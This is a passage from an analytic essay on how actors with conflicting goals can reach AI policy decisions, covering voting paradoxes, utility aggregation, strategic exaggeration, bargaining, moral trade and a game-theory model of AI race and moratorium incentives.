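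He suggests that Sen's rule might favour the simpler model because the gain in accuracy is too small to compensate for the loss of explanation, though he admits this isn't clear-cut. But that judgment is a trade-off, and the elimination rules were supposed to work without one. Someone else might think the two percentage points matter more, because the service makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, and Sen's rule gives no grounds for rejecting that view.

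The agency had also tested a third model, which combined a decision tree with six simple formulas. It was right 74% of the time and people could interpret it. It beat the neural network on both accuracy and explanation, so most of the conflict disappears. De Fine Licht still sees possible reasons to keep the neural network, such as its potential to improve and a government instruction to adopt AI that the simpler models might not satisfy. But an instruction to use AI looks like a means to better public services, and by his own distinction it should give way when it leads to worse ones.

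A question about fairness remained after the analysis. Some groups of jobseekers find work less often than others, and mathematicians have proved that no model can then meet every standard definition of fairness at once. One such definition requires the rate of each kind of error to be the same in every group. Someone has to choose a definition, and de Fine Licht would give the choice to a committee that included jobseekers, caseworkers, unions, employers and lawyers. The agency had not set up any such procedure when it introduced the tool, so his account shows how the procedure might work but provides no evidence that it does.

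The choice between the strict plan and the open plan is a clear case of a fundamental conflict. Elimination removes neither plan, so the decision would go to the procedure, whose requirements are harder to meet here than in an employment office. A catastrophe could affect everyone on Earth, including people no committee can consult. The publicity requirement may conflict with safety if the evidence about risk explains how to build a weapon. The relevance requirement could admit or exclude the argument for a national lead, because an American lead serves the common good of Americans but not that of the Chinese.

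Appeal and revision cause the most difficulty. A jobseeker whom the tool wrongly turned away can appeal, and the agency can correct its mistake. Citizens can revise the strict plan later only if the agency that reads their messages still allows them to organise against it, and nobody can revise the open plan after an extinction. People using a procedure that relies on correcting mistakes therefore have a reason to favour plans that leave people able to correct them. That preference isn't neutral between the actors, and Trump, Häggström and Altman would each have to accept it before the procedure began.

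## Combining the judgements of actors with different goals

De Fine Licht's procedure ends in a vote or something similar. Even if every participant has a clear ranking of the options by then, the group still needs a rule for combining the rankings into one decision, and two reasonable rules can produce different decisions from the same rankings.

### Who gets a vote

Suppose four actors accept every figure in the invented four-option example and disagree only about the weights. Each gives 40% of the weight to one goal and 20% to each of the other three. Their totals are:

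| Option | Catastrophe actor | Early-benefits actor | Spread-of-power actor | Public-control actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 58 | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| Regulate | 50 | 44 | 38 | 58 |
| Defend | 44 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Accelerate | 38 | 58 | 50 | 44 |

If the four actors vote on the options two at a time, every contest ends in a 2–2 tie. For example, the catastrophe and public-control actors prefer the pause to acceleration, while the other two prefer acceleration.

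The tie disappears as soon as one actor stays away:

| Actor left out | Option that beats every rival 2–1 |
|---|---|
| Public control | Defend |
| Early benefits | Pause |
| Catastrophe | Accelerate |
| Spread of power | Regulate |

This happens because the actors form two pairs with exactly opposite rankings, so the votes within each pair cancel in every contest. The catastrophe actor is paired with the early-benefits actor, and the public-control actor with the spread-of-power actor. When the public-control actor is missing, the spread-of-power actor's vote decides every contest, so the group's ranking matches hers.

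Whoever chooses the participants can therefore choose the result without changing any figure or opinion. They can do this by adding participants as well as by removing them. If the catastrophe actor's organisation split into two groups with the same weights, the pause would win every contest 3–2. Real negotiations also include only some actors. Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord, and no campaign group did.

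### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer rule than majority voting might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that every possible rule has some serious fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a good rule might be expected to meet:

1. It works whatever rankings people bring to it.
2. It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
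3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group must share whatever everyone else wants.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options. Majority voting meets four of them but fails the second, because it can produce the same cycles as outranking.

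Another well-known rule, the Borda count, never produces a cycle but fails the fifth condition. With four options, each voter gives 4 points to her first choice, 3 to her second, 2 to her third and 1 to her last. In the four-option example every option gets 10 points. If the catastrophe actor loses faith in regulation and moves it from second place to last, defend moves up a place on her list and beats the pause by 11 points to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

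The fourth condition is less strict than it may sound. When the public-control actor stays away, the spread-of-power actor wins every contest, but she isn't a dictator, because the other two would outvote her if they agreed. The economist Aanund Hylland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made the same point about a person who happens to be on the winning side of every democratic vote.

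A voting rule only has to work for the rankings that people actually have, so the theorem doesn't seem to justify some political scientists' conclusion that "the will of the people" is an illusion. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well when the options lie along a line and everyone likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option.

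The four options do lie along a line from the longest delay to the shortest: pause, regulate, defend, accelerate. Two of the actors fit Black's pattern, but the other two don't. The spread-of-power actor likes defend best but prefers the pause to regulate, even though regulate is closer to defend. The public-control actor likes regulate best but prefers accelerate to defend, even though defend is closer to regulate. If the first preferred regulate to the pause and the second preferred defend to accelerate, regulate would beat the pause 3–1 and defend would beat accelerate 3–1. The group would still have to choose between regulate and defend, but a fifth voter could settle that.

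Christian List and colleagues found evidence in 2013 that discussion sometimes moves people's rankings towards this pattern. Discussion can help only if people come to see the choice as mainly about one thing. In AI policy, people disagree about both speed and who should hold power, and a plan's position on one is a poor guide to its position on the other.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

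Arrow's rules use rankings and ignore how strongly people feel, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Utility here is a number that represents how much someone prefers one thing to another.

Amartya Sen found that measuring the strength of each person's preferences escapes the theorem only if the measurements can be compared between people. A patient and an investor might each care twice as much about speed as about public control, but we still wouldn't know which of them would lose more from a ten-year pause.

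Most people would say that a patient who will die without a new drug loses more than an investor who has to wait for his profits. If the group accepts such comparisons, it can use several rules to choose a strategy. It can choose the one with the highest total utility, as utilitarians recommend. It can also follow the philosopher John Rawls and choose the one that is best for whoever ends up worst off.

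In the four-option example, both rules produce another tie if the actors' totals can be compared without adjustment. Every option gets 190 points in total and 38 from the actor who likes it least. But if the early-benefits actor is the dying patient and the group decides to count his points double, accelerate gets 248, defend 240, regulate 234 and the pause 228.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The group's preferences do the same, with the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. From these assumptions he proved that the group's utility has to be a weighted sum, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

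group utility = (w₁ × utility of person 1) + (w₂ × utility of person 2) + … + (wₙ × utility of person n)

The assumptions lead to adding utilities, even though none of them mentions addition. An example with two coin tosses helps show why. The first toss decides whether all Americans or all Chinese get a cure, and the second decides whether everyone in both countries gets it or nobody does. Each patient has a 50% chance of the cure under either toss, so if patients care only about their own treatment, they are all indifferent between the tosses, and the group must be too. Adding utilities gives the same answer. A rule that also values equality would favour the second toss, which never leaves one country with the cure and the other without it. Someone who finds the second toss fairer therefore has to reject at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

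The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It can't even imply that they should be equal, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. Multiplying the patient's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone decides how his unit compares with the investor's.

In the four-option example, the actors' weights affect the result in the same way as the criteria's weights, so moving one percentage point of weight between two actors is enough to break the tie. A group might give each actor the same weight, or weight actors by the number of people they represent, which would make a large country count for far more than any AI company. People who accept all of Harsanyi's argument could still disagree about which weighting to use.

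### Why it pays to exaggerate

A group could avoid comparing utilities by averaging the weights that its members give to the criteria. In the four-option example, each criterion then gets 25%, and all four options tie at 47.5.

But the catastrophe actor can do better by lying. If she claims to put 100% of her weight on avoiding catastrophe, the group's average weight on it rises to 40% and the other three weights fall to 20% each. These averages match her true weights, so the group's totals become the same as her own: 58 for the pause, 50 for regulate, 44 for defend and 38 for accelerate. Any of the other three actors could do the same for their favourite.

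If all four claim 100% for their own goal, the averages return to 25% and nobody has gained. But an actor who stays honest while the others exaggerate does very badly. If the catastrophe actor reports her true weights while the other three claim 100% for their own goals, catastrophe gets only 10% and the other criteria get 30% each. Accelerate then wins with 57 points and the pause comes last with 37, the exact reverse of her ranking. Each actor therefore has a reason to exaggerate, regardless of what the others do, and the reported weights are no longer evidence of what anyone values.

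If we took the median weight, this lie wouldn't change the result. The four reported weights for catastrophe would be 100%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and their median is still 20%. But if the catastrophe actor really did care about nothing else, her honest report would have no effect either. Two actors who coordinated their claims could still move the median.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule without a lottery gives somebody a reason to misreport their preferences in some situation, unless one voter always decides the result or at most two options can ever win. Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom the Borda count is named, is said to have answered complaints about misreporting by saying that his scheme was for honest people. Two medieval supporters of the same method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, wanted voters to swear oaths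 and strip themselves of all sins before voting.

The sacrifices an actor will make are better evidence of its goals than its claims are. If a lab says it cares only about avoiding catastrophe but will delay its next model by only two weeks, the other actors have good reason to discount what it says.

### Giving every actor an equal say

Another defence against exaggeration is to put every actor's scores on the same scale before adding them. The simplest version scores each actor's worst option 0 and best option 100.

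This defeats the 100% trick, because the catastrophe actor's honest totals of 58, 50, 44 and 38 become 100, 60, 30 and 0, the same as her exaggerated totals. She can still gain by falsely claiming that regulate is as good as the pause and that the other two strategies are worthless. Regulate then wins with 230 points, against 190 for the pause, so she gets her second choice for certain instead of a four-way tie settled by chance.

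Giving every actor an equal range also lets a terrible option change the result, even if nobody wants it. Suppose we add the reckless race from earlier, which has a 22% chance of catastrophe, and let it score below 0 on the original scale. All four actors rank it last. The catastrophe actor dislikes it most, so her range grows from 20 points to 78, and rescaling that range to 100 squeezes her scores for the other four options close together. The early-benefits actor's range grows only from 20 to 38, so his preferences keep more of their weight. The average scores are now 77 for the pause, 80 for regulate, 82 for defend and 84 for accelerate, so adding the reckless race has decided the vote for accelerate. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that irrelevant options and lies can both change the result of every method of this kind, unless the method ignores unanimous preferences or has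 a dictator.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives a further objection to equal ranges. The paper mainly discusses one person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each theory fair weight. In its example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that sorts all acts into right and wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying.

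If both theories are given the same range, the absolutist's gap between right and wrong is as large as the utilitarian's gap between its two extremes. The lie is then as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie's 1% credence in absolutism outweighs her 99% credence in utilitarianism. Campaigners who divide AI policies into only acceptable and unacceptable would have the same advantage over people who make finer distinctions.

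Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend equal variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it depends on every option, not just the best and worst. Suppose one actor scores four options 100, 100, 0 and 0, and another scores them 100, 50, 50 and 0. Their ranges are equal, but the first actor's standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 50 and the second's is about 35. Giving them equal variance makes each of the second actor's points count about 1.4 times as much as each of the first's.

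Their argument for variance starts from an actor who gives every option the same score and so has no influence on the result. An actor's influence grows as their scores move away from that position. If distance is measured in a straight line, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so actors whose scores have equal variance have equal influence. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other methods, such as giving every actor's scores the same range. The team prefers variance partly because a second argument, based on how much a little extra voting power would be worth to each theory, also supports it.

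All four actors in the example have the same variance, so the result is still a tie. But crude bluffing becomes risky. If the catastrophe actor gives the pause 100 and everything else 0, accelerate wins. By scoring the other three options equally, she gives up her influence over which of them does best.

The group must also decide which options to include when it measures variance. If it uses only the options in the current vote, a person whose life depends on the result gets no more say than someone who barely cares. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would measure variance across all the decisions a person might face, so that some decisions can count for more than others under each theory. They admit that this is much harder to apply, and say they are looking for the correct standard, not a practical procedure. A government using this method would have to know how much each actor cared about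 every other issue.

Equal say is better justified between people than between theories, because a theory can't be treated unfairly. It also stops one person with very strong preferences from deciding everything. But the dying patient may object that he has more at stake, and that the method was designed to ignore this. People can also lie about their scores, a problem that doesn't arise with theories.

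### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Bostrom's (2009) metaphor of a moral parliament. A person who is unsure about morality imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises, and she does what they decide.

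In their example, Kira has to choose her dinner. She would enjoy a pork pie most, then pasta with clams, then lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare and favour the pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 follow a rule against eating pork. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry because, although few would put it first, none strongly objects to it.

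The delegates have a reason to compromise because they believe that a lottery will decide. An option with 30% of the votes gets a 30% chance of winning, so even a large majority gains by making a deal with a small minority. If each of the four actors in the four-option example had 25 delegates, and all the delegates voted for their actor's favourite, each option would have a 25% chance. That lottery is worth 47.5 to each actor, so the delegates would have a reason to bargain for any plan that scored above 47.5 for all four.

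A lottery could select an option that almost everyone hates, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote as if there will be a lottery, but then choose the option with the most votes. They accept that real delegates would realise that no lottery will be held. An actual parliament would have to choose between holding the lottery, with a 25% chance of selecting accelerate in the example, and losing part of the incentive to compromise. Governments seem very unlikely to let a draw decide how much risk of extinction to take.

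Newberry and Ord also set aside the problem of delegates who misrepresent what they want. This works because Kira's delegates are imaginary. Her confidence in each moral theory determines how many seats it gets, but nothing similar determines how many seats China or OpenAI should get. Real actors could also respond to losing a vote by leaving and training a larger model.

Real negotiators can still use two features of the design. They can give seats to people rather than organisations, so that an organisation can't gain seats by splitting in two. They can also settle several issues together, so that an actor that cares a lot about export controls and little about audits can concede on audits in return for support on export controls. The actor still can't get more votes by declaring every issue vital.

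The two exercises also have different purposes. Kira wants to do the right thing, while a government has to justify its laws to people who think the laws are wrong. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, try to connect these two questions, which philosophers have mostly studied separately. A person can reasonably stop giving seats to one of her theories if she concludes it was a mistake, but a government can't stop giving seats to citizens because it concludes they are mistaken.

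### When actors also disagree about the facts

The four actors all accepted the same performance table. Real actors often disagree about the table as well as the weights, which creates a new difficulty.

Suppose the United States and China each assign a value of 10 to winning the AI race, 6 to a treaty that ends it and 0 to losing it. (The figures are invented.) Each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each therefore values racing at 7 and prefers it to the treaty. But they can't both be right. If the American estimate is correct, China has only a 30% chance, and racing is worth 3 to China. Whatever the true odds, racing is worth 10 to the two countries together, and the treaty is worth 12.

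A mediator might average the two governments' beliefs, which gives each a 50% chance, and then add up their values. She would choose the treaty even though both governments prefer the race, which violates the Pareto principle.

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers every method, not only averaging, that forms the group's beliefs from its members' beliefs and the group's values from its members' values. It proves that if the group must accept any belief that all its members share and never reject an option that everyone prefers, then the group's beliefs must be those of one member.

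The French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. If the group follows the usual theory of rational choice and the Pareto principle, it has to copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stronger version of the principle, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, no rule works. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this only because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

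Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the Pareto principle is the condition to give up. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Half of them want to be rid of the country's old way of life and expect the bridge to sweep it away. The other half want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact while adding a little convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because the people agree on the bridge for conflicting reasons. He thinks that an international organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give their agreement no weight. *Philippe Mongin*, a tribute to him, gives the example of two countries that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning, much like the two governments in the AI race.

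Mongin's argument holds even if everyone is rational. An outsider needs a reason to prefer the bridge, and the only reasons available are the people's own, which conflict. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether the bridge is a good or bad idea.

Mongin considers a narrower principle, under which unanimity counts only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values behind their choice. This avoids the impossibility. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid it similarly, by respecting unanimity only on choices where everyone agrees about the probabilities. The group's values are then a weighted sum of its members' values, and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs.

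However, a weighted average of beliefs can depend on whether the mediator averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the two governments put the chance of an American win at 70% and 30%, and a new report doubles the odds of that outcome. If the mediator averages first and then updates on the report, she gets 67%. If the governments update first and she then averages, she gets 64%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group that wants to stay rational as it learns has to combine beliefs geometrically, by multiplying them and taking roots. Here, that gives 67% in either order. Dietrich keeps only a minimal version of the Pareto principle, so his result doesn't justify the race.

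Averaging experts' beliefs can be a mistake even when the experts agree about the facts. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, and the same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose two labs each have a 1% chance of finding a certain fault in their own model, and both find it. Each lab knows only its own result, so each is 99% sure that exactly one of the two models has the fault. A regulator who averaged their opinions would also be 99% sure, and would be wrong. The regulator could avoid this mistake by asking the labs why they were so confident, which would reveal that both had found the fault. The labs would also have reached the right answer if they had shared their results first.

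A unanimous vote can still be a legitimate way to decide. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions should come from the people. *Pareto principle* quotes Broome's 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, where he calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" of two better ideas: that people's preferences should decide what happens, and that what is good for each person is good overall.

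Campaigners and AI companies could both support a licensing law in Congress while expecting opposite results from it. The campaigners might expect licences to slow the labs down, while the companies expect them to replace stricter state laws and let the labs go faster. Congress would have every right to pass the law, but the broad support would be poor evidence that the law is a good one, and at least one side would want to change it once the results came in.

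Mongin's definition also covers people whose reasons differ but don't conflict, and his argument is weaker in those cases. For example, Amodei and the Townhall columnist want embedded evaluators to check different things, but the same evaluators could check both, so each man could get what he wants without the other being wrong about the facts.

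## Finding measures that actors with different goals can accept

Actors who can't agree on a goal or a ranking of whole strategies may still agree on a single measure. For example, Amodei and the Townhall columnist agree on embedded evaluators.

### One measure, several reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people settle on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, and leave their deeper principles out. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because an obscure plant may contain a medicine.

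Sunstein's best example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had the evidence to do that in detail. The commission abandoned both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given in the past.

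An agreement like this also makes defeat easier to accept. If Congress rejects a campaigner's audit rule for a narrow reason, such as its cost, she has lost a vote, but Congress hasn't rejected her view that extinction matters. However, Sunstein warns that an agreed result can still be bad. The commission, for example, may have copied the judges' prejudices when it adopted their average sentences.

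Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using such agreements in AI policy. They worried about a split between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study the dangers of much stronger AI. They suggested four areas where the two groups could work together: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and limits on using AI to watch and manipulate citizens. One researcher might oppose manipulation because it harms people now, and another because a future government could use it to make its own values permanent.

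Stix and Maas's evidence that unity helps is historical. Scientists who jointly opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for a US–Soviet treaty in 1972, while nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public and may have lost influence. Three or four cases can't show that unity caused these outcomes, and the AI proposals are only sketches. Stix and Maas recommend the method only when action is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

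They also warn against agreements that are too vague to act on. "Developers should be responsible" commits nobody to anything, whereas a certificate can require three named safety tests. John Nelson makes a similar complaint in *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, about a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A hundred prominent people signed it, but it didn't specify what anyone should do. AI company employees were more specific in their July letter, where they asked for tools to pace progress.

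Even when people agree on a specific measure, they can fall out over it later if they supported it for different reasons and circumstances change. Suppose a security official and a pause campaigner both support a government register of the chips used to train frontier models. The official wants to keep the chips away from China, and the campaigner wants governments to know where they are so that they can enforce a pause. If the United States and China later agree to pause together, the campaigner will want Chinese inspectors to see the register and the official will want to hide it from them. Their original agreement wasn't a case of Mongin's spurious unanimity, because both were right about what the register would do.

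Supporters can reduce this danger by telling each other in advance what would make them withdraw their support, and by setting a date to review the law. But that conversation may restart the quarrel they had agreed to avoid.

### Building a package

Combining measures can win over actors who would reject each measure by itself. In the four-option example, regulate does worst on the spread of power. Suppose the government adds defensive spending, and pays smaller firms to build cyber and biological defences on their own computers. The invented scores change as follows:

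| Option | Catastrophe avoided | Early benefits | Spread of power | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 60 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Regulate with defensive spending | 75 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

In the original units, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6% to 4.5%, and the share of computing power outside the three largest developers rises from 0% to 20%. The package dominates regulation alone, so all four actors prefer it. If each actor puts 40% of the weight on its own goal and 20% on each of the other three, the package scores 64 points for the catastrophe actor, 55 for the early-benefits actor, 57 for the spread-of-power actor and 69 for the public-control actor. It would beat the pause by four votes to none, and defend and accelerate by three votes to one.

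This comparison is unfair because only regulate has been improved. The spending added 15 points to its second-best score and 40 to its worst. If supporters of the other options found similar improvements, accelerate would score 40 for avoiding catastrophe, 100 for early benefits, 75 for the spread of power and 30 for public control. All four improved options would then tie again, at 61.25 points with equal weights.

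The table leaves out the cost of defensive spending. If cost is added as a fifth criterion, the package no longer dominates regulation alone, which is cheaper. Suppose regulation alone scores 100 on cost and the package scores 0, where a higher score means cheaper. If every actor gives cost 5% of the weight, all four still prefer the package. At 11%, the early-benefits and public-control actors switch to regulation alone, and at 17% all four prefer it.

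### What happens if the talks fail

An actor will compare a proposed package with what happens without an agreement. Suppose all four actors must consent, and AI development accelerates if they don't. The early-benefits actor can then get 58 points by refusing, so he rejects the other three options. He rejects even regulation with defensive spending, which is worth 55 points to him, although the others would gain between 7 and 26 points from it.

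Any other default would have a similar effect, because each of the four options is some actor's favourite. If the default were a pause, the catastrophe actor would refuse the other three options but accept the package, because she prefers it even to the pause.

If Congress can't agree on a federal safety law, the labs keep training under state laws and the voluntary accord. People who are content with that only need to delay the vote. A law can reverse this advantage, for example by requiring a licence to train frontier models that expires every two years unless Congress renews it. A deadlock would then stop the training.

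To get the early-benefits actor's consent, the other three have to offer him something. Here are two invented deals, both based on regulation with defensive spending:

- **Slower deal:** Quicker approvals cut the delay from 7 years to 5.5, but the chance of catastrophe rises from 4.5% to 5.5%.
- **Faster deal:** The delay falls to 4 years and the chance of catastrophe is again 5.5%, but fewer public hearings lower the public control rating from 10 to 8.

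| Outcome | Catastrophe actor | Early-benefits actor | Spread-of-power actor | Public-control actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (no agreement) | 38 | 58 | 50 | 44 |
| Slower deal | 63 | 59 | 58 | 70 |
| Faster deal | 62 | 61 | 57 | 65 |

All four actors prefer either deal to no agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for choosing between such deals. For each deal, calculate how much every actor gains compared with no agreement, then multiply the gains together. The deal with the largest product wins:

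- Slower deal: 25 × 1 × 8 × 26 = 5,200
- Faster deal: 24 × 3 × 7 × 21 = 10,584

The faster deal wins, although the slower one has more total points (250 against 245). Multiplying favours deals that give everyone a worthwhile gain, and the slower deal gives the early-benefits actor only one point. The rule also doesn't require comparing one actor's points with another's. If we doubled all the early-benefits actor's points, both products would double and the faster deal would still win.

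The result depends on the default. If failure to agree meant a pause, the products would be 29,400 for the slower deal and 17,940 for the faster one, so the slower deal would win even though no one's goals had changed. We therefore can't use Nash's rule to judge whether a bargain is fair if the default is unfair. Under the rule, a lab would get a better deal because it could make everyone else worse off by walking away.

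### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord studies bargains that are possible because people's moral views differ. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the deal, although neither has changed the other's mind.

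People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Suppose a group that wants a pause and a group that wants acceleration each plan to spend $1 million lobbying over the same bill. If their efforts would cancel out, both groups should prefer to give the $2 million to something they both value, such as vaccine research.

The trade can work even if both groups are overconfident. If each group thinks its own lobbyists are twice as effective as its opponent's, it expects the two campaigns together to do only as much good as $500,000 of its own lobbying. The vaccine money is four times that amount, so each group should still trade if it thinks a dollar of vaccine research does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar of its own lobbying.

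Sometimes no single option is better than the default for both sides. Ord suggests they could take turns, toss a coin or add a side payment. Governments would probably prefer side payments. The two deals above work this way, since the catastrophe actor accepts an extra percentage point of risk in return for the early-benefits actor's consent.

Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle. Each side has to know that the other is keeping its promise, and inspections or forfeitable deposits can help with this. Each side also has to know that the other wouldn't have done the same thing anyway, which no contract can settle. For example, if campaigners support a bill that a lab wants in return for the lab delaying a model, the lab may have already planned the delay. Ord thinks this problem is smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character, conditions that a ten-year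 treaty between rival states would hardly meet.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Rivals that don't trust each other may still stop racing to develop AI if stopping is in their own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two states would stop. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

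In the model, each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses can also win safely. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C is its harm relative to the value of winning.

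Suppose the two states are equally capable. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to 82% under the assumptions of the paper's main illustration. Racing therefore gives it

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. Beyond that point, neither state wants to break a joint pause.

Pausing while the other state races is much harder to justify. The chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival is still taking the risk. C has to be about 8.9 before pausing alone is worthwhile. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show how these thresholds change:

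| Two equal states | C needed to keep a joint pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but who will win is less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, racing and pausing can both be stable. Each state would pause if it expected the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. Below the lower threshold, both states race.

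A state that is well ahead has more reason to be careful than the laggard does. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both do the same thing. It would pause at any C above about 1.4, whatever its rival did, but the laggard would keep racing until C reached about 3.6. Between those values, the leader would pause while the laggard raced, which would give the laggard a better chance of overtaking it.

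This partly supports the view that a pause hands the lead to a rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI that is based on the same research, quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the model, a state that pauses alone gives up much of its chance of winning, so the warning is a good argument against pausing alone. It is a weaker argument against a joint pause, which leaves the odds unchanged.

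Racing may also be less attractive than its supporters assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator come to power at home, and that China might start a preventive war before the United States gained that monopoly.

The result could fail to hold for several reasons. Governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be, and Trump has dismissed the warnings. Roussel and colleagues show that concern has grown since 2023, but much of their evidence comes from experts and opinion polls, and the government measures they cite, such as new safety institutes, are far weaker than a moratorium. A joint pause could also fail because neither state can verify that the other is complying, as the KU Leuven essay acknowledges. The researchers expect a pause to be harder with more than two rivals,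 and they note that leaders facing an election may not do what is best for their country in the long run.

The word "pause" is also misleading, because a pausing state can still build superintelligence and win. The model compares careful development with careless development, so it is less useful for understanding a ten-year halt, in which nobody would win until training resumed. It also assumes that maximum care removes the danger completely.

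### What experts want and what they expect

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to look for common ground. This is a survey in several rounds, designed to bring out experts' disagreements rather than produce a consensus. They invited 203 experts on European AI policy, and 29 took part between April and June 2024. The first round had 22 respondents and the second had 19, including 12 from the first. Most participants were academics, policymakers or people from think tanks and campaign groups.

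In the first round, the experts rated how desirable and how probable various developments were, from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings:

| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance by 2030 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| New forms of citizen participation in the EU, such as citizen panels | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.9 | 3.2 |
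| Severe safety restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| AI moving too fast for governments to keep up | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The experts therefore wanted citizen participation but doubted they would get it. They ranked it last in importance among five aspects of AI governance, but people can want something and still think that other things should come first. The ranking was also close, with an average position of 3.1 for participation and 2.8 for transparent and fair AI, which came first. Respondents found the ranking questions so hard that the researchers dropped them from the second round. When the experts instead chose the three most important gaps in EU policy, 45% included the lack of participation. Only the concentration of power in large US companies got more votes.

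Someone looking for an acceptable measure needs to keep these ratings separate. A low probability is a reason for a campaigner to put her effort elsewhere, but not for a legislator to vote against a measure she wants. The survey also can't show what AI companies would accept, because it had only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second. In the second round, 80% of the experts opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but that share might have been different with more industry respondents.

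The experts came closer to agreement on enforcement. Asked what would keep EU rules effective as AI changes, 84% said it was important to give the authorities enough resources. People who want a law for different reasons all need someone to enforce it, so they can agree on this even if they disagree about what the law is for.

### Progress, safety and participation together

In TIME in 2023, Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, which studies AI risks, argued that people don't have to choose between AI progress, safety and democratic participation. They proposed that governments invest in beneficial uses of existing AI, fund research on trustworthy AI, put AI under democratic oversight, and monitor who is training powerful models.

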